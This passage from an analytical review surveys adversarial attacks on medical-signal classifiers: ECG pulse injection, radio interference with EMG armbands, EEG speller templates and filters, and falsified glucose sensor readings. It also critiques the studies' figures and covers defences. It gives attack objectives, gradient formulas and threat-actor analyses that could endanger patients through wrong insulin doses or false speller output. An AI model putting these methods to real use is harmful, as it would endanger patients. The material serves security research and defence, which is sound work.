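In simulation, the supraventricular pulse succeeded up to 65.4% of the time and the ventricular pulse 56.2%. The first figure is just above the researchers' threshold of 65%, so it partly reflects the trade-off they chose. A taller pulse might have misled the network more often, but the software would have been more likely to count it as a heartbeat.

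### From simulation to a live ECG

For the hardware test, Ono and colleagues recorded a volunteer with no known heart defects, so every beat should have counted as normal. They added the pulses to the electrical signal through a wired connection before the recorder digitised it. They ran ten two-minute trials for each condition, with 40 pulses in each trial. The table shows the average number of beats per trial that the network assigned to each class.

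| Signal added | Normal | Supraventricular | Ventricular | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138.6 | 11.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Supraventricular pulse | 124.2 | 16.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ventricular pulse | 112.6 | 44.9 | 3.1 | 0.5 |

The supraventricular pulse added about five beats of its target class, and the ventricular pulse about three. The researchers therefore report 3 to 5 successes in 40 attempts, or roughly 8% to 12%. At the success rates from simulation, the supraventricular pulse would have succeeded about 26 times and the ventricular pulse about 22.

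The smaller pulse's effect is also uncertain. The network wrongly labelled 11.6 beats per trial as supraventricular without an attack and 16.4 with the smaller pulse. The paper gives only averages, so the increase could partly be ordinary variation between trials.

The ventricular pulse moved only three beats into the intended class, but it raised the number of supraventricular labels by 33, far more than the pulse designed to produce them. In total, the network labelled about 37 more beats per trial as something other than normal. That total is the relevant measure for an attacker who only wants a healthy heart to look ill.

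Some of the 37 may not have been heartbeats. The average number of beats detected rose from 150 to 161, so the software may have counted some pulses as beats, although the volunteer's heart rate could also have differed between trials. The paper reports no comparison with an ordinary pulse of the same height, so the effect of the pulse's shape can't be separated from the effect of its size.

Ono and colleagues suggest three reasons for the fall in targeted success. The hardware added noise. The injection program stretched each pulse to fit the average gap between recent heartbeats, which could differ from the next gap. Finally, a pulse that landed on a tall peak changed the maximum height of the trace. The system rescales every beat to run from 0 to 1, so a higher peak shrinks the rest of the beat. The objective doesn't include this effect because it adds the pulse after the beat has been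 rescaled.

The physical constraints also made the attack easier for people to notice. Adversarial beats are larger and less smooth than the perturbations in the digital ECG attacks. The researchers say a specialist who looked at the trace would probably become suspicious, and their attack assumes that nobody will look at it.

### Who has both motive and access

Ono and colleagues considered four kinds of attacker for a system in which patients wear a monitor and a central classifier reads the results.

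| Attacker | Motive | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Hiding an arrhythmia to avoid the cost of treatment | Wears the device, but probably doesn't know the model |
| Hospital staff | Billing for unnecessary tests and drugs | Maintain the device and may know the model |
| Device manufacturer | A share of the profits from a hospital's fraud | The most extensive access to the device |
| Insurer or pharmacy | Profits that depend on the diagnosis | Very little, so needs an accomplice |

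They concluded that hospital staff were the likeliest attackers. The hardware attack rarely reached its target even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, and they expected an attacker without that knowledge to do worse. Patients would also want abnormal beats to look normal, which is the opposite of the aim tested.

The researchers argue that a dishonest doctor would need only a few successes, because three or four supraventricular beats in a row can be a reason to prescribe medication. But the successes would have to be consecutive, and if each pulse had an independent 12% chance, any three in a row would all succeed only about once in 580 tries. The ventricular pulse would produce three successes in a row much more often, though the paper doesn't discuss using it this way.

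A doctor with access to both the device and the model may also be able to alter the stored recording, which is easier to control than an injected signal. Injecting a signal makes more sense for someone who can reach the sensor but not the data, such as a patient, but that person is less likely to know the model.

### Radio interference with muscle sensors

A wired attack requires someone to handle the equipment, but *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-Based Gesture Recognition Networks* (Xie, 2025) describes an attack that works from a distance. The target is an armband that recognises seven hand gestures using electromyography (EMG), which measures the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. Such systems can control artificial hands, so a misread gesture could cause an unintended movement.

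Xie computed the perturbation in advance with PGD, using a stored muscle signal and full knowledge of the network. The attacker doesn't know when the wearer will move, so Xie averaged the gradient over time to produce a steady disturbance that needs no synchronisation. The same radio signal reaches all eight electrodes, so the attacker can't choose a separate perturbation for each. Xie therefore averaged the gradient across the electrodes too.

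The table gives the network's accuracy in percent at the lowest of three transmission powers. Without interference, accuracy was 97.8%. The fixed signal was based on an earlier attack on brain-wave sensors and imitated a fist gesture.

| Distance | Designed perturbation | Random noise | Fixed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 52.1 | – | – |
| 1 m | 58.3 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| 3 m | 86.4 | 93.0 | 94.2 |
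| 5 m | 93.8 | – | – |

The effect faded quickly with distance and grew with power. At the highest power, the network misread 61.8% of gestures at one metre and 28.2% at three metres. The error rate also depended on the transmitter's direction. At one metre and the lowest power, it was 41.7% with the transmitter facing the armband and 21.8% from the opposite side.

At one metre, the designed signal reduced accuracy by 39.5 percentage points, but random noise reduced it by 22.6, more than half as much. The design made a larger difference to the attacker's control. The designed signal produced the intended wrong gesture 25.2% of the time, compared with 1.1% for noise and 5.4% for the fixed signal.

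These figures need more caution than the ECG figures. The paper describes a person performing gestures near a transmitter, but it also describes the test data as an existing dataset from several people. A transmission can't affect recordings made earlier, so it is unclear how many of the results come from live measurements.

Some of the numbers also conflict. The paper mostly gives the perturbation as 1% to 10% of the muscle signal's amplitude, but once gives it as 10% to 50%, and its reported signal-to-perturbation ratios imply about 10% to 32%. The statistical table lists the fall from 97.8% to 75.2% under random noise as not significant, which is hard to reconcile with the small spread it gives for both values.

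Xie acknowledges that the experiments were done in a controlled laboratory and assumed full knowledge of the network. The proposed defences, including shielding and adversarial training, remain untested.

### What a success rate on files can't tell

The fall from 65.4% to about 12% in the ECG experiment can't be attributed to hardware alone, because the heartbeats also differed. The simulation used beats of all five classes from a public dataset, while the live test used normal beats from one healthy person. The researchers could separate the two effects by recording the volunteer without interference, adding the same pulses in software and comparing the results with the live injections. Xie's study doesn't isolate the effect of hardware either, because it gives no success rate for the same perturbation added directly to the stored signals.

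There is also no fixed factor for converting a digital success rate into a physical one. With the ventricular pulse, physical interference reduced the attacker's control over the answer but still often made the answer wrong. Results from one device may also not apply to another. *SoK*, a review of electromagnetic attacks by Jiang, Long and colleagues, finds that existing studies are often highly specific to one device and poorly compared with one another.

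Researchers still mostly test attacks on stored recordings, partly because they can compare the result with the original signal. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026) added attacks to 627 recordings that contain both an ECG and a pulse measured with light. One attack replays both signals together so that they agree. It evaded every detector tested and suppressed 48% of the heart-rate alarms on records with real emergencies, even though the monitor required the two signals to agree.

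That result applies directly to an intruder who controls the data after digitisation. A physical attacker would have to replace two different signals at once and keep them consistent, which neither the ECG nor the muscle experiment attempted. A success rate on files measures how the classifier responds once false values reach it, but not how likely an attacker is to get those values past the sensor. Physical attacks may also become more effective than the low rate on the live ECG suggests, because that rate comes from a first prototype whose designers had already identified several ways to improve it.

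## Brain-computer interfaces: one perturbation for signals not yet recorded

A brain-computer interface classifies signals as they arrive, so a live attacker has to choose the perturbation before the signal exists. Ono and colleagues faced the same problem with heartbeats. Researchers had already been working on it for brain signals, and they have found several ways around it, but have tested these only on stored recordings.

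Brain-computer interfaces let a person control a computer, wheelchair or exoskeleton without using muscles. Most use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, each providing one channel. A classifier reads a short stretch of all the channels, called a trial, and infers what the person intended. That intention remains the correct label even if the signal is altered.

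### How a speller infers a letter

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes three common brain-computer interface designs. In the first, the user imagines moving a hand, a foot or the tongue, and the classifier identifies which. The other two record the brain's response to something on a screen, and both can be used as spellers. For people paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a speller may be the only way to communicate.

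A P300 speller shows a grid of six rows and six columns, which flash one at a time in random order while the user looks at one character. About 250 to 500 milliseconds after that character's row or column flashes, the EEG voltage briefly rises, a response called the P300. The classifier labels the EEG after each flash as containing a P300 or not, and the speller selects the character where the identified row and column cross. Because EEG is noisy, the speller repeats the flashes. With 15 repeats, one character takes 31.5 seconds.

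In the other kind of speller, all characters flicker at once, each at its own frequency. The visual part of the brain oscillates at the frequency of the character the user is looking at, a response called the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP). The software compares the EEG with sine waves at each frequency and picks the character whose frequency matches best.

### Why the usual attacks come too late

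Zhang and Wu (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, attacked three neural networks with a version of FGSM that uses the network's own prediction in place of the correct label. FGSM and PGD both compute a gradient at the input, so they need the whole trial. By the time the trial is complete, the interface has already received it, and it is too late to perturb it.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) call this requirement causality in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*. They compare it to attacking a voice command, where the speaker's phone has already received the command by the time an attacker has recorded all of it and computed a perturbation. They and Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, solve this by computing one perturbation from old recordings and adding it to every new trial as it starts.

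### One perturbation for every trial

Liu and colleagues look for the perturbation v that minimises

E[ℓ(x + v)] + α · C(v), with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ξ.

E is the average over the training trials, C is an optional penalty on the perturbation's size, and α is the penalty's weight. For an untargeted attack, ℓ is the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so lowering ℓ lowers that probability. For a targeted attack, ℓ is minus the logarithm of the target class's probability. The program uses the gradient over batches of trials to update v, and clips v to the budget ξ after each step.

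They tested three networks on three public datasets: P300 responses from eight people, reactions to good or bad feedback from 26 people, and four kinds of imagined movement from nine people. The table shows the balanced accuracy of one of the networks, EEGNet, in percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so a network that always predicts the same class scores 50 with two classes and 25 with four. The noise had the same maximum amplitude as the perturbation, 0.2 on the scale of the normalised EEG.

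| Task | No attack | Random noise | Universal perturbation | Same perturbation on every channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 79 | 79 | 50 | 66 |
| Reaction to feedback | 73 | 64 | 50 | 58 |
| Imagined movement | 61 | 48 | 25 | 37 |

The universal perturbation made the network useless on all three tasks, although noise alone accounts for about a third of the fall on imagined movement. An attacker with a radio transmitter would have to use the version in the last column, as in Xie's muscle-sensor attack. That version was clearly weaker, and it had no effect on another network, ShallowCNN, which stayed at 74% on imagined movement.

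Researchers usually give the size of an EEG perturbation in decibels, as the ratio of the signal's power to the perturbation's. At 20 decibels, the perturbation has a tenth of the EEG's amplitude. With a penalty on size, the universal perturbations measured between 17.7 and 23.5 decibels, or roughly 7% to 13% of the EEG's amplitude. The main accuracy results come from a version without the penalty, whose perturbations reached 19% of the EEG's amplitude on the P300 data. The penalty barely weakened the attack on that data, so the smaller figures are a fair guide to the perturbation size an attacker needs.

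The attacker also needs to know when a trial begins. Liu and colleagues therefore trained smaller perturbations, covering only some channels and part of the trial, at random positions. These perturbations still made the classifier assign trials to a chosen class regardless of position, but smaller ones did so less reliably.

### Making a speller write a chosen letter

Zhang and colleagues attacked spellers that use older statistical methods in place of neural networks, because those methods were then the most common in practice. For the P300 speller, they wanted a short template that makes any flash look like one the user was waiting for. They took every training flash that had produced no P300, computed the direction that most quickly lowers the loss for the label "P300", and added the directions together:

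P = −Σ ∇ₓL(x, "P300") / ‖∇ₓL(x, "P300")‖.

Dividing by the length gives each flash equal weight. The printed formula lacks the minus sign, without which the template would have the opposite effect. Frequencies outside 0.1 to 15 Hz were then removed, and the first 350 milliseconds were kept and scaled. To make the speller write Z, the attacker adds the template each time Z's row or column flashes, and doesn't have to know which letter the user wants.

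For the SSVEP speller, the template must make the EEG match the sine waves at the attacker's chosen frequency. The speller measures the match by the largest eigenvalue of a matrix S, and this eigenvalue is hard to differentiate. It can't be smaller than the average of all the eigenvalues, so the attack raises the average, which is easy to compute from the diagonal of S. The attack also keeps the template between 7 and 90 Hz, so that the speller's filter does not remove it, and penalises its size.

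The table gives the percentage of characters that came out as the user or the attacker wanted. The last two rows are averages over eight people.

| Speller and user | User's letter, no attack | User's letter, random noise | User's letter, attack | Attacker's letter, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300, user A | 91 | 92 | 4 | 95 |
| P300, user B | 93 | 91 | 5 | 91 |
| P300, ALS patients | 96 | 94 | 30 | 55 |
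| SSVEP | 87 | 86 | 22 | 80 |

The templates were about 5% to 9% as large as the EEG they were added to. More repeats normally make a P300 speller more reliable, but they give the attacker more chances to add the template. User A's speller wrote the attacker's letter 82.5% of the time with five repeats and 95% with 15.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. One ALS patient's speller wrote the attacker's letter every time, while another's still wrote the patient's intended letter 98% of the time. The SSVEP results come from only the eight users, out of 35, whose spellers worked best without an attack. Two of the eight seemed fairly resistant, but on a different SSVEP decoder the same templates produced the attacker's chosen letter at least 90% of the time for all eight, so the apparent resistance depended as much on the decoder as on the person.

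Random noise is a weak baseline for attacks on an SSVEP speller, because the speller is built to detect regular oscillations. A plain sine wave of similar size, at a random one of the speller's 40 frequencies, cut the average score from 87% to 68%. A signal at a frequency the speller uses can therefore do much of the damage without optimisation.

Timing matters far more for the P300 speller than for the SSVEP speller. When Zhang and colleagues added the P300 template late, the user's score quickly recovered and the attacker's fell, so hiding the exact times of the flashes might be a useful defence. Delays had little effect on the SSVEP template, because a delayed sine wave keeps its frequency and the speller compares the EEG with both a sine and a cosine, which lets it find a match at any delay. SSVEP templates also usually worked on people other than the one they were made for, whereas P300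 templates almost never did.

### A filter in place of an added signal

These early attacks add a fixed waveform. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead mixes the channels by multiplying the voltages at each moment by a fixed matrix W, which has one row and one column per channel. For two channels, if W has ones on its diagonal and 0.05 elsewhere, readings of 10 and −4 microvolts become 9.8 and −3.5.

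The filter uses only the voltages of the current moment, so it satisfies causality, and it works continuously, so the attacker doesn't need to know when a trial starts. The attack chooses W to minimise

E[−L(Wx, y) + α · MSE(Wx, x)],

where L is the classifier's loss and MSE is the mean squared difference between the filtered and original EEG. A larger α gives a fainter change. The program searches for the largest α that still brings the classifier down to chance on a separate set of trials.

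On test trials from the same people, the filter cut EEGNet's balanced accuracy from 80.7% to 48.3% on P300 responses and from 66.5% to 25.2% on imagined movement. Random filters lowered it by less than half a percentage point on either task. In tests on new people, a filter computed on one network also brought two other networks to within five points of chance, so the attacker may not need the victim's model. Meng and colleagues could also use a filter to trigger a backdoor after adding filtered trials with false labels to the training data.

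The price is access. A transmitter can't mix the channels in precise proportions, but a few altered lines in the signal-processing software can.

### Attacks through scalp maps

Doctors who diagnose epilepsy often look at maps of the scalp as well as the raw traces. Each map shows the strength of one frequency band across the head, with colours filling the gaps between electrodes. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbing BEAMs*, attacked networks that read these maps. Their program can't follow a gradient from the map back to the EEG, because the conversion is not differentiable, so it works in stages:

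1. It runs FGSM on the maps.
2. It reads off the change at each electrode's position.
3. It adds that change to the strength of the matching frequency band in the EEG.
4. It converts the result back into ordinary EEG traces.

This attack misled networks that take maps as input up to 59% of the time. A second version, which concentrates its changes on a few electrodes and moments, reached 80%. The altered EEG misled raw-EEG networks only 1% of the time, so a hospital could have caught the attack by running both kinds of network and comparing their outputs. A small change to the attack removed that protection, raising the top success rate on raw-EEG networks to 64% without increasing distortion. Both versions compute a new perturbation for each recording, which suits someone who edits stored files but not a live attacker.

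### Attacking a private model through its public parts

Developers increasingly start from an EEG foundation model, a network that someone else has pretrained on large collections of recordings. Its main part, the encoder, turns each trial into a list of numbers, and the developer trains a classifier on those numbers. Many encoders are public even when the finished model is private. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) asked in *SW-ProxyCE* whether the public encoder alone is enough to attack the private model without querying it.

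The attacker needs a few labelled trials of the same task. The program passes 20 trials per class through the encoder and averages the outputs for each class to get a prototype. Encoder outputs vary widely in some directions even within a class, so the program shrinks those directions and stretches the others before scoring a new trial by its cosine similarity to each prototype. It then treats the scores as classifier outputs and takes one FGSM step of 0.1 standard deviations to raise the loss.

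The table shows balanced accuracy on four kinds of imagined movement, for people whose recordings were not in the training data. Chance is 25%.

| Public encoder | Encoder left unchanged | Encoder retrained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 48.0 → 23.6 | 52.3 → 37.0 |
| Neuro-GPT | 41.2 → 15.6 | 54.9 → 38.6 |
| CBraMod | 45.4 → 13.5 | 53.7 → 46.8 |
| MIRepNet | 49.7 → 5.6 | 58.3 → 9.7 |

Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy by less than one point in every case. Retraining the encoder gave some protection, except with MIRepNet, which its developers had pretrained specifically for imagined movement. Across imagined-movement classification, emotion recognition and seizure detection, the attack lowered the accuracy of models built on the other three encoders by an average of 22.9 points, compared with 5.9 points for an attack that only pushed the encoder's output away from its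 original value.

The 20 labelled trials per class came from the same dataset as the victim's training data, which helps the attacker. In a harder test, Cong and colleagues used 74 trials per class from one person in a different dataset, and the average fall was still 16.7 points. The bigger limitation is that the attack is not causal, because it needs the complete trial and its correct label. It works without access to the victim's model, but it brings back the problem that universal perturbations had solved, since it cannot perturb a signal that has not yet been recorded.

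### Smaller models are no safer

Portable interfaces often run compressed models to save memory and power. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested whether compression changes the effect of an attack. They either removed the smallest half of a network's weights or stored its numbers with 8 bits instead of 32. PGD had a budget of 0.005 standard deviations. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Version | No attack | PGD |
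|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | Full | 57.4 | 22.8 |
| EEGNet | Half the weights | 58.4 | 23.6 |
| EEGNet | 8-bit | 57.4 | 22.6 |
| ShallowConvNet | Full | 57.7 | 42.4 |
| ShallowConvNet | Half the weights | 57.5 | 42.1 |
| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit | 57.6 | 42.1 |

Compression made almost no difference. Perturbations made using the full EEGNet were also 99% as damaging to the 8-bit version as a direct attack, and 96% as damaging to the version with half the weights. An attacker who has the full model can therefore use it to attack the compressed one. The 8-bit results were similar when the researchers ran the models on a small commercial processor, where at least 94.9% of the predictions matched the simulation.

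These figures also suggest that an attacker needs a much larger perturbation when it must be chosen before the signal is recorded. With access to the whole trial, PGD reduced EEGNet's accuracy on imagined movement to chance with a budget of 0.005. The universal perturbations of Liu and colleagues typically needed a budget of about 0.2 for their full effect, which is 40 times as large. The ratio is only rough because the studies processed the recordings differently.

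### Adversarial training after alignment

Adversarial training normally makes EEG classifiers worse on clean signals. Chen, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy*, suspected that this was partly because the network has to learn to handle the attacks as well as EEG's variation between people and sessions.

They therefore align the recordings before the usual adversarial training. For the N trials of one session, they compute the average covariance R̄ = (1/N) Σ XₙXₙᵀ, which measures how strong each channel is and how the channels vary together. They then replace each trial X with R̄^(−1/2)X, which gives every session the same average covariance, with equally strong and uncorrelated channels.

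The table shows EEGNet's accuracy in classifying four kinds of imagined movement after training on one session and testing on another. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and its perturbation budgets here are 0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations. The adversarial training used PGD.

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack, 0.03 | AutoAttack, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not aligned | 60.8 | 7.3 | 0.9 |
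| Adversarial (0.01), not aligned | 56.0 | 33.7 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary, aligned | 69.8 | 34.5 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial (0.01), aligned | 73.3 | 51.1 | 36.3 |
| Adversarial (0.03), aligned | 70.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 |
| Adversarial (0.05), aligned | 67.5 | 59.2 | 53.0 |

Without alignment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points. With alignment, mild adversarial training raised it by 3.5 points, and only the strongest setting reduced it. On this dataset, the two larger networks improved at every training strength, but EEGNet lost 2.3 points at the strongest PGD setting and 4.3 points at the strongest FGSM setting. The paper's claim that clean accuracy improved regardless of training strength therefore holds only for the larger networks. Alignment itself lowered accuracy on one of the five datasets.

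The protection was much weaker on a harder task with six kinds of movement. Even after the strongest training, DeepCNN scored 34.2% without an attack and 7.6% under AutoAttack at 0.05. That was the largest perturbation size tested, a quarter of the 0.2 used for universal perturbations. The perturbations were also added after alignment, so the tests don't cover attacks on the raw EEG from which the program computes R̄.

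Alignment might weaken an adversarial filter. Both multiply the channels by a fixed matrix, and if an attacker's filter covers a whole session, alignment cancels all of the filter's effect except a rotation of the channels. That rotation could still mislead the network. Chen and colleagues tested only FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, not adversarial filters.

Chowdhury and Hossain (2026), in *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, report that their small network was 88.2% accurate without an attack and between 99.9% and 100% accurate under FGSM at three strengths. Another network in the same table rose from 47.7% to 99.4%. Accuracy probably rises because the attack reveals the correct label. FGSM uses that label to choose its perturbation, so a network trained on such examples can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Chowdhury and Hossain attribute the scores to their image-like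 inputs and to averaging several networks, but neither explains why accuracy should be higher with the attack than without it.

### Who could alter the signal, and who would notice

Most of these attacks assume that someone can change the data passing from the electrodes to the classifier. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a review of neurotechnology security, describes several ways this could happen. An attacker could replace a device's firmware during manufacture, shipping or a routine update, or swap the device for a counterfeit. Someone within about a metre could disturb the device's electronics with equipment that costs a few hundred dollars.

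Of these, altered firmware fits the published attacks best, because it could add a template at the right moment or apply a filter to every channel. Injected interference is much harder to control, as the attempts on ECG and muscle sensors showed. But an intruder who controls the firmware could also ignore the EEG and send any letter or command directly, so a perturbation is useful mainly when the intruder can reach the signal but not the output, or wants the logs to look normal.

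The claim that nobody would notice the perturbation has been tested less well for EEGs than for ECGs. Zhang and colleagues and Meng and colleagues relied on plots of the traces, their frequencies and their distribution over the scalp, in which the changes were barely visible. Neither group asked EEG specialists to pick out altered recordings. Zhang and colleagues also averaged the responses to thousands of flashes and saw hardly any difference, which is a stricter check because averaging cancels the random part of the EEG but not a fixed template. However, only about a fifth of the flashes without a P300 carried the template, so it would have appeared in the average at a fraction of its real size.

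In epilepsy diagnosis, a specialist who inspects the EEG is a real safeguard. Nobody normally watches the EEG while a speller is running, so the user is the most likely to notice a fault, by seeing the wrong letters appear. Most users would then stop using the speller. But an ALS patient with no other way to communicate might be unable to report the fault, and Zhang and colleagues point out that doctors could mistake the patient's silence for an inability to communicate. In a wheelchair, one wrong command could cause harm before the user had time to react. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) raises the possibility that an attacker could steer the user into danger.

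All of the experiments, including the test on a commercial processor, used recorded EEG, so they don't show how a live user would react to an attack. A user who saw a wrong letter might concentrate harder, look away or give up, and each would change the next signal. The brain also responds measurably to bad feedback, and one of the datasets used by Liu and colleagues contains recordings of this response. A speller could use that response to detect that it had written the wrong letter, unless the attacker disguised it as well.

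## Blood glucose: false readings compared with random noise

A person with diabetes may not notice that a glucose reading is false until the resulting insulin dose has taken effect, whereas someone using a speller can see a wrong letter on the screen. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lets tissues absorb glucose from the blood, so they have to take it as a drug. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) warn that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. Injected insulin takes up to six hours to act fully and cannot be removed once a pump has delivered it.

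An automated insulin delivery system works as a loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and sends the reading to a phone app. The app uses recent readings to choose a dose, a pump delivers it, and the insulin lowers the glucose that the sensor measures next. A machine learning model can forecast glucose half an hour or an hour ahead to help the app calculate a dose, or serve as a safety monitor that checks whether a dose is dangerous before the pump delivers it.

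Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, note that the automated pumps then on sale did not use machine learning, although US regulators had authorised apps that use it to recommend doses. The attack experiments used research models with recorded patient data or simulated patients.

### Pushing a forecast upwards

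In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) attacked a published forecasting model because the makers of commercial apps keep their algorithms confidential. They used data from six patients in OhioT1DM, a public dataset with about eight weeks of glucose readings per patient, along with meals, insulin doses and heart rate. Without an attack, the model's typical error was 18.2 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) for forecasts 30 minutes ahead.

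The attacker wants the model to forecast high glucose when the patient's glucose is normal or low, so that the app recommends insulin the patient doesn't need. To do this, the attacker intercepts the sensor's Bluetooth link and replaces its readings. The attacker can see the meals and doses stored on the phone but can't change them, and doesn't know the model's parameters. A program called URET tries sequences of edits, such as raising or replacing a reading, and ranks them by their effect on the model's loss. To measure that effect, the attacker needs the model's outputs or a good imitation of the model.

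False readings had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL when the patient was fasting, and between 180 and 499 after a meal. Glucose counts as high above the lower limit in each state, and 499 is the highest reading in the dataset. The table gives the attack's success rate for the most and least resistant patients.

| Change in the forecast | Patient | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to high | Patient 2 (most resistant) | 67.4 | 44.2 |
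| Normal to high | Patient 5 (least resistant) | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| Low to high | Patient 3 (most resistant) | 72.4 | 28.0 |
| Low to high | Patient 5 (least resistant) | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The loose limits on false readings help explain the high success rates. They keep each reading within a possible range, but they don't restrict how far it can be from the true one or how fast consecutive readings can change. A true reading of 75 could become 300. A good model that receives a run of high readings should forecast high glucose, so the harm comes mainly from the false record, as it did with altered hospital records. The researchers didn't compare URET with a simpler attack, such as sending a constant reading of 250, so it is unclear how much the search for the best false values adds.

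After meals, the attack failed in 72% of its attempts to turn patient 3's low forecasts into high ones, even though it could use glucose values up to 499. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that some patients' richer histories produce more robust models, but they did not test this.

### Training a detector on the patients who resist attack

Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, repeated the attack on six more patients and used the differences between patients to improve a defence. The defence is a detector that checks each reading before the forecasting model receives it. The researchers first calculated a risk for every moment of the attack:

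risk = S · (original forecast − attacked forecast)².

The multiplier S is larger for more dangerous mistakes. It is 64 when a low forecast becomes high, 32 when a normal one becomes high, and only 2 when a normal one becomes low. If an attack moves a forecast from 90 to 210 mg/dL, the squared difference is 14,400 and the risk is 32 × 14,400 = 460,800. The researchers chose these multipliers themselves because they had no access to medical specialists, and they acknowledge that the choice could affect the results.

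They then grouped patients whose risk changed similarly over time. Three of the 12 patients made up the less vulnerable groups. The grouping doesn't match the success rates perfectly, because patient 3, the hardest of the first six to push from low to high, was among the more vulnerable.

The researchers trained three kinds of detector on these three patients and compared them with detectors trained on all 12. The nearest-neighbour detector compares a reading with the most similar training examples. The one-class detector draws a boundary around normal data. MAD-GAN uses neural networks that learn to generate realistic series, and flags readings that don't fit. Recall is the share of false readings that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The table shows the relative change from training on the three patients instead of all 12.

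| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | +27.5% | −5% |
| One-class | +16.8% | +7.5% |
| MAD-GAN | Unchanged at 100% | About the same |

Training on three randomly chosen patients, repeated ten times, gave the first two detectors lower average recall than training on the three less vulnerable patients. The improvement therefore doesn't come simply from using fewer patients.

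Elnawawy and colleagues attribute the result to how often each patient's real glucose is abnormal. Two of the three less vulnerable patients had the highest share of normal readings in their groups, so a false high reading stands out against their data. When a detector also trains on patients whose glucose is often high, it learns to accept high readings, including false ones.

Every false reading in the experiment was high, so a detector could score well just by treating high readings as suspicious. It might then reject accurate high readings that show a patient needs insulin. The researchers accept some extra false alarms because they consider a missed attack more dangerous. They tested only one attack, and an attacker who raised readings by smaller amounts might be harder to catch.

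### One reading, one value

A realistic attack on glucose forecasts must give each reading the same value in every window that contains it. If a window holds six readings, or 30 minutes of data, the 10:00 reading affects six forecasts, from the window ending at 10:00 to the one ending at 10:25. An attacker altering readings over Bluetooth could not raise it by 8 mg/dL in one window and lower it by 5 in the next, because the app stores a single value for 10:00.

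*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* turns this into a formal condition. If vₜ is the true value at time t and pₜ is its perturbation, every window that includes time t must contain the same value vₜ + pₜ, with

|pₜ| ≤ ε|vₜ|.

With ε = 0.1, an attacker could change a reading of 120 to anything between 108 and 132, but would have to use the same value in all six windows.

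To choose pₜ, the attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to pₜ in every window that includes it and adds the gradients. It then moves pₜ in the direction of the total. If three windows give gradients of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2, the total is 0.7 and the attack raises pₜ, even though this slightly lowers the loss in the third window. The tested version also carries over momentum from earlier rounds.

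The researchers tested the attack on electricity and traffic data, with windows of 96 values and a budget of 10%. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each model. The table shows the increase in mean squared forecasting error, averaged over four models.

| Data | Best earlier attack | Unified attack |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Electricity consumption | 8.4% | 25.7% |
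| Road traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The comparison favours the new method. Earlier attacks produce a different value for each window, and the researchers made them consistent by picking one at random. Averaging the values might have preserved more of the attacks' effect.

The method also needs information that a live attacker doesn't have. To set the value for 10:00, it uses windows that end later and the true future values that the model is trying to forecast. It therefore suits someone who edits a stored history. An attacker on a live glucose sensor has to choose the 10:00 reading at 10:00 and can't change it when choosing the 10:05 reading. Live EEG attacks have the same causality problem.

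*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) traces a consistent perturbation through a moving window at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Bent crystals in its Large Hadron Collider steer stray particles away from the beam and into an absorber. As a crystal rotates, two monitors record the particles lost from the beam, and operators use a neural network to detect from both signals when the crystal is aligned. The researchers used attacks to find the worst errors that ordinary noise and beam fluctuations could cause, not to study sabotage.

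They define an *adversarial sequence* as a run of consecutive misclassified windows in which each window adds one new sample and keeps the earlier perturbations unchanged. In one recording, a single perturbation changed the network's classification from "channeling" (aligned) to "partial well" (a weaker effect at the wrong angle), and the change lasted through the targeted windows, 190 to 205. Consistent attacks can therefore cause lasting errors, but we can't tell how often from one chosen recording.

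The study also found that preprocessing can make an attack look much stronger than it is. The software rescales each window to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the values 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If an attack changes the last value to 1.32, the mean is no longer 0, and no real signal could produce that window after rescaling. When an attack changed the rescaled values directly, the network seemed to keep only 9.5% of its predictions, but it kept 76.7% when Fink and colleagues counted only the changes that also worked in the real system. A glucose model that rescales each window would need the same check.

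### Noise and attack on the same insulin monitor

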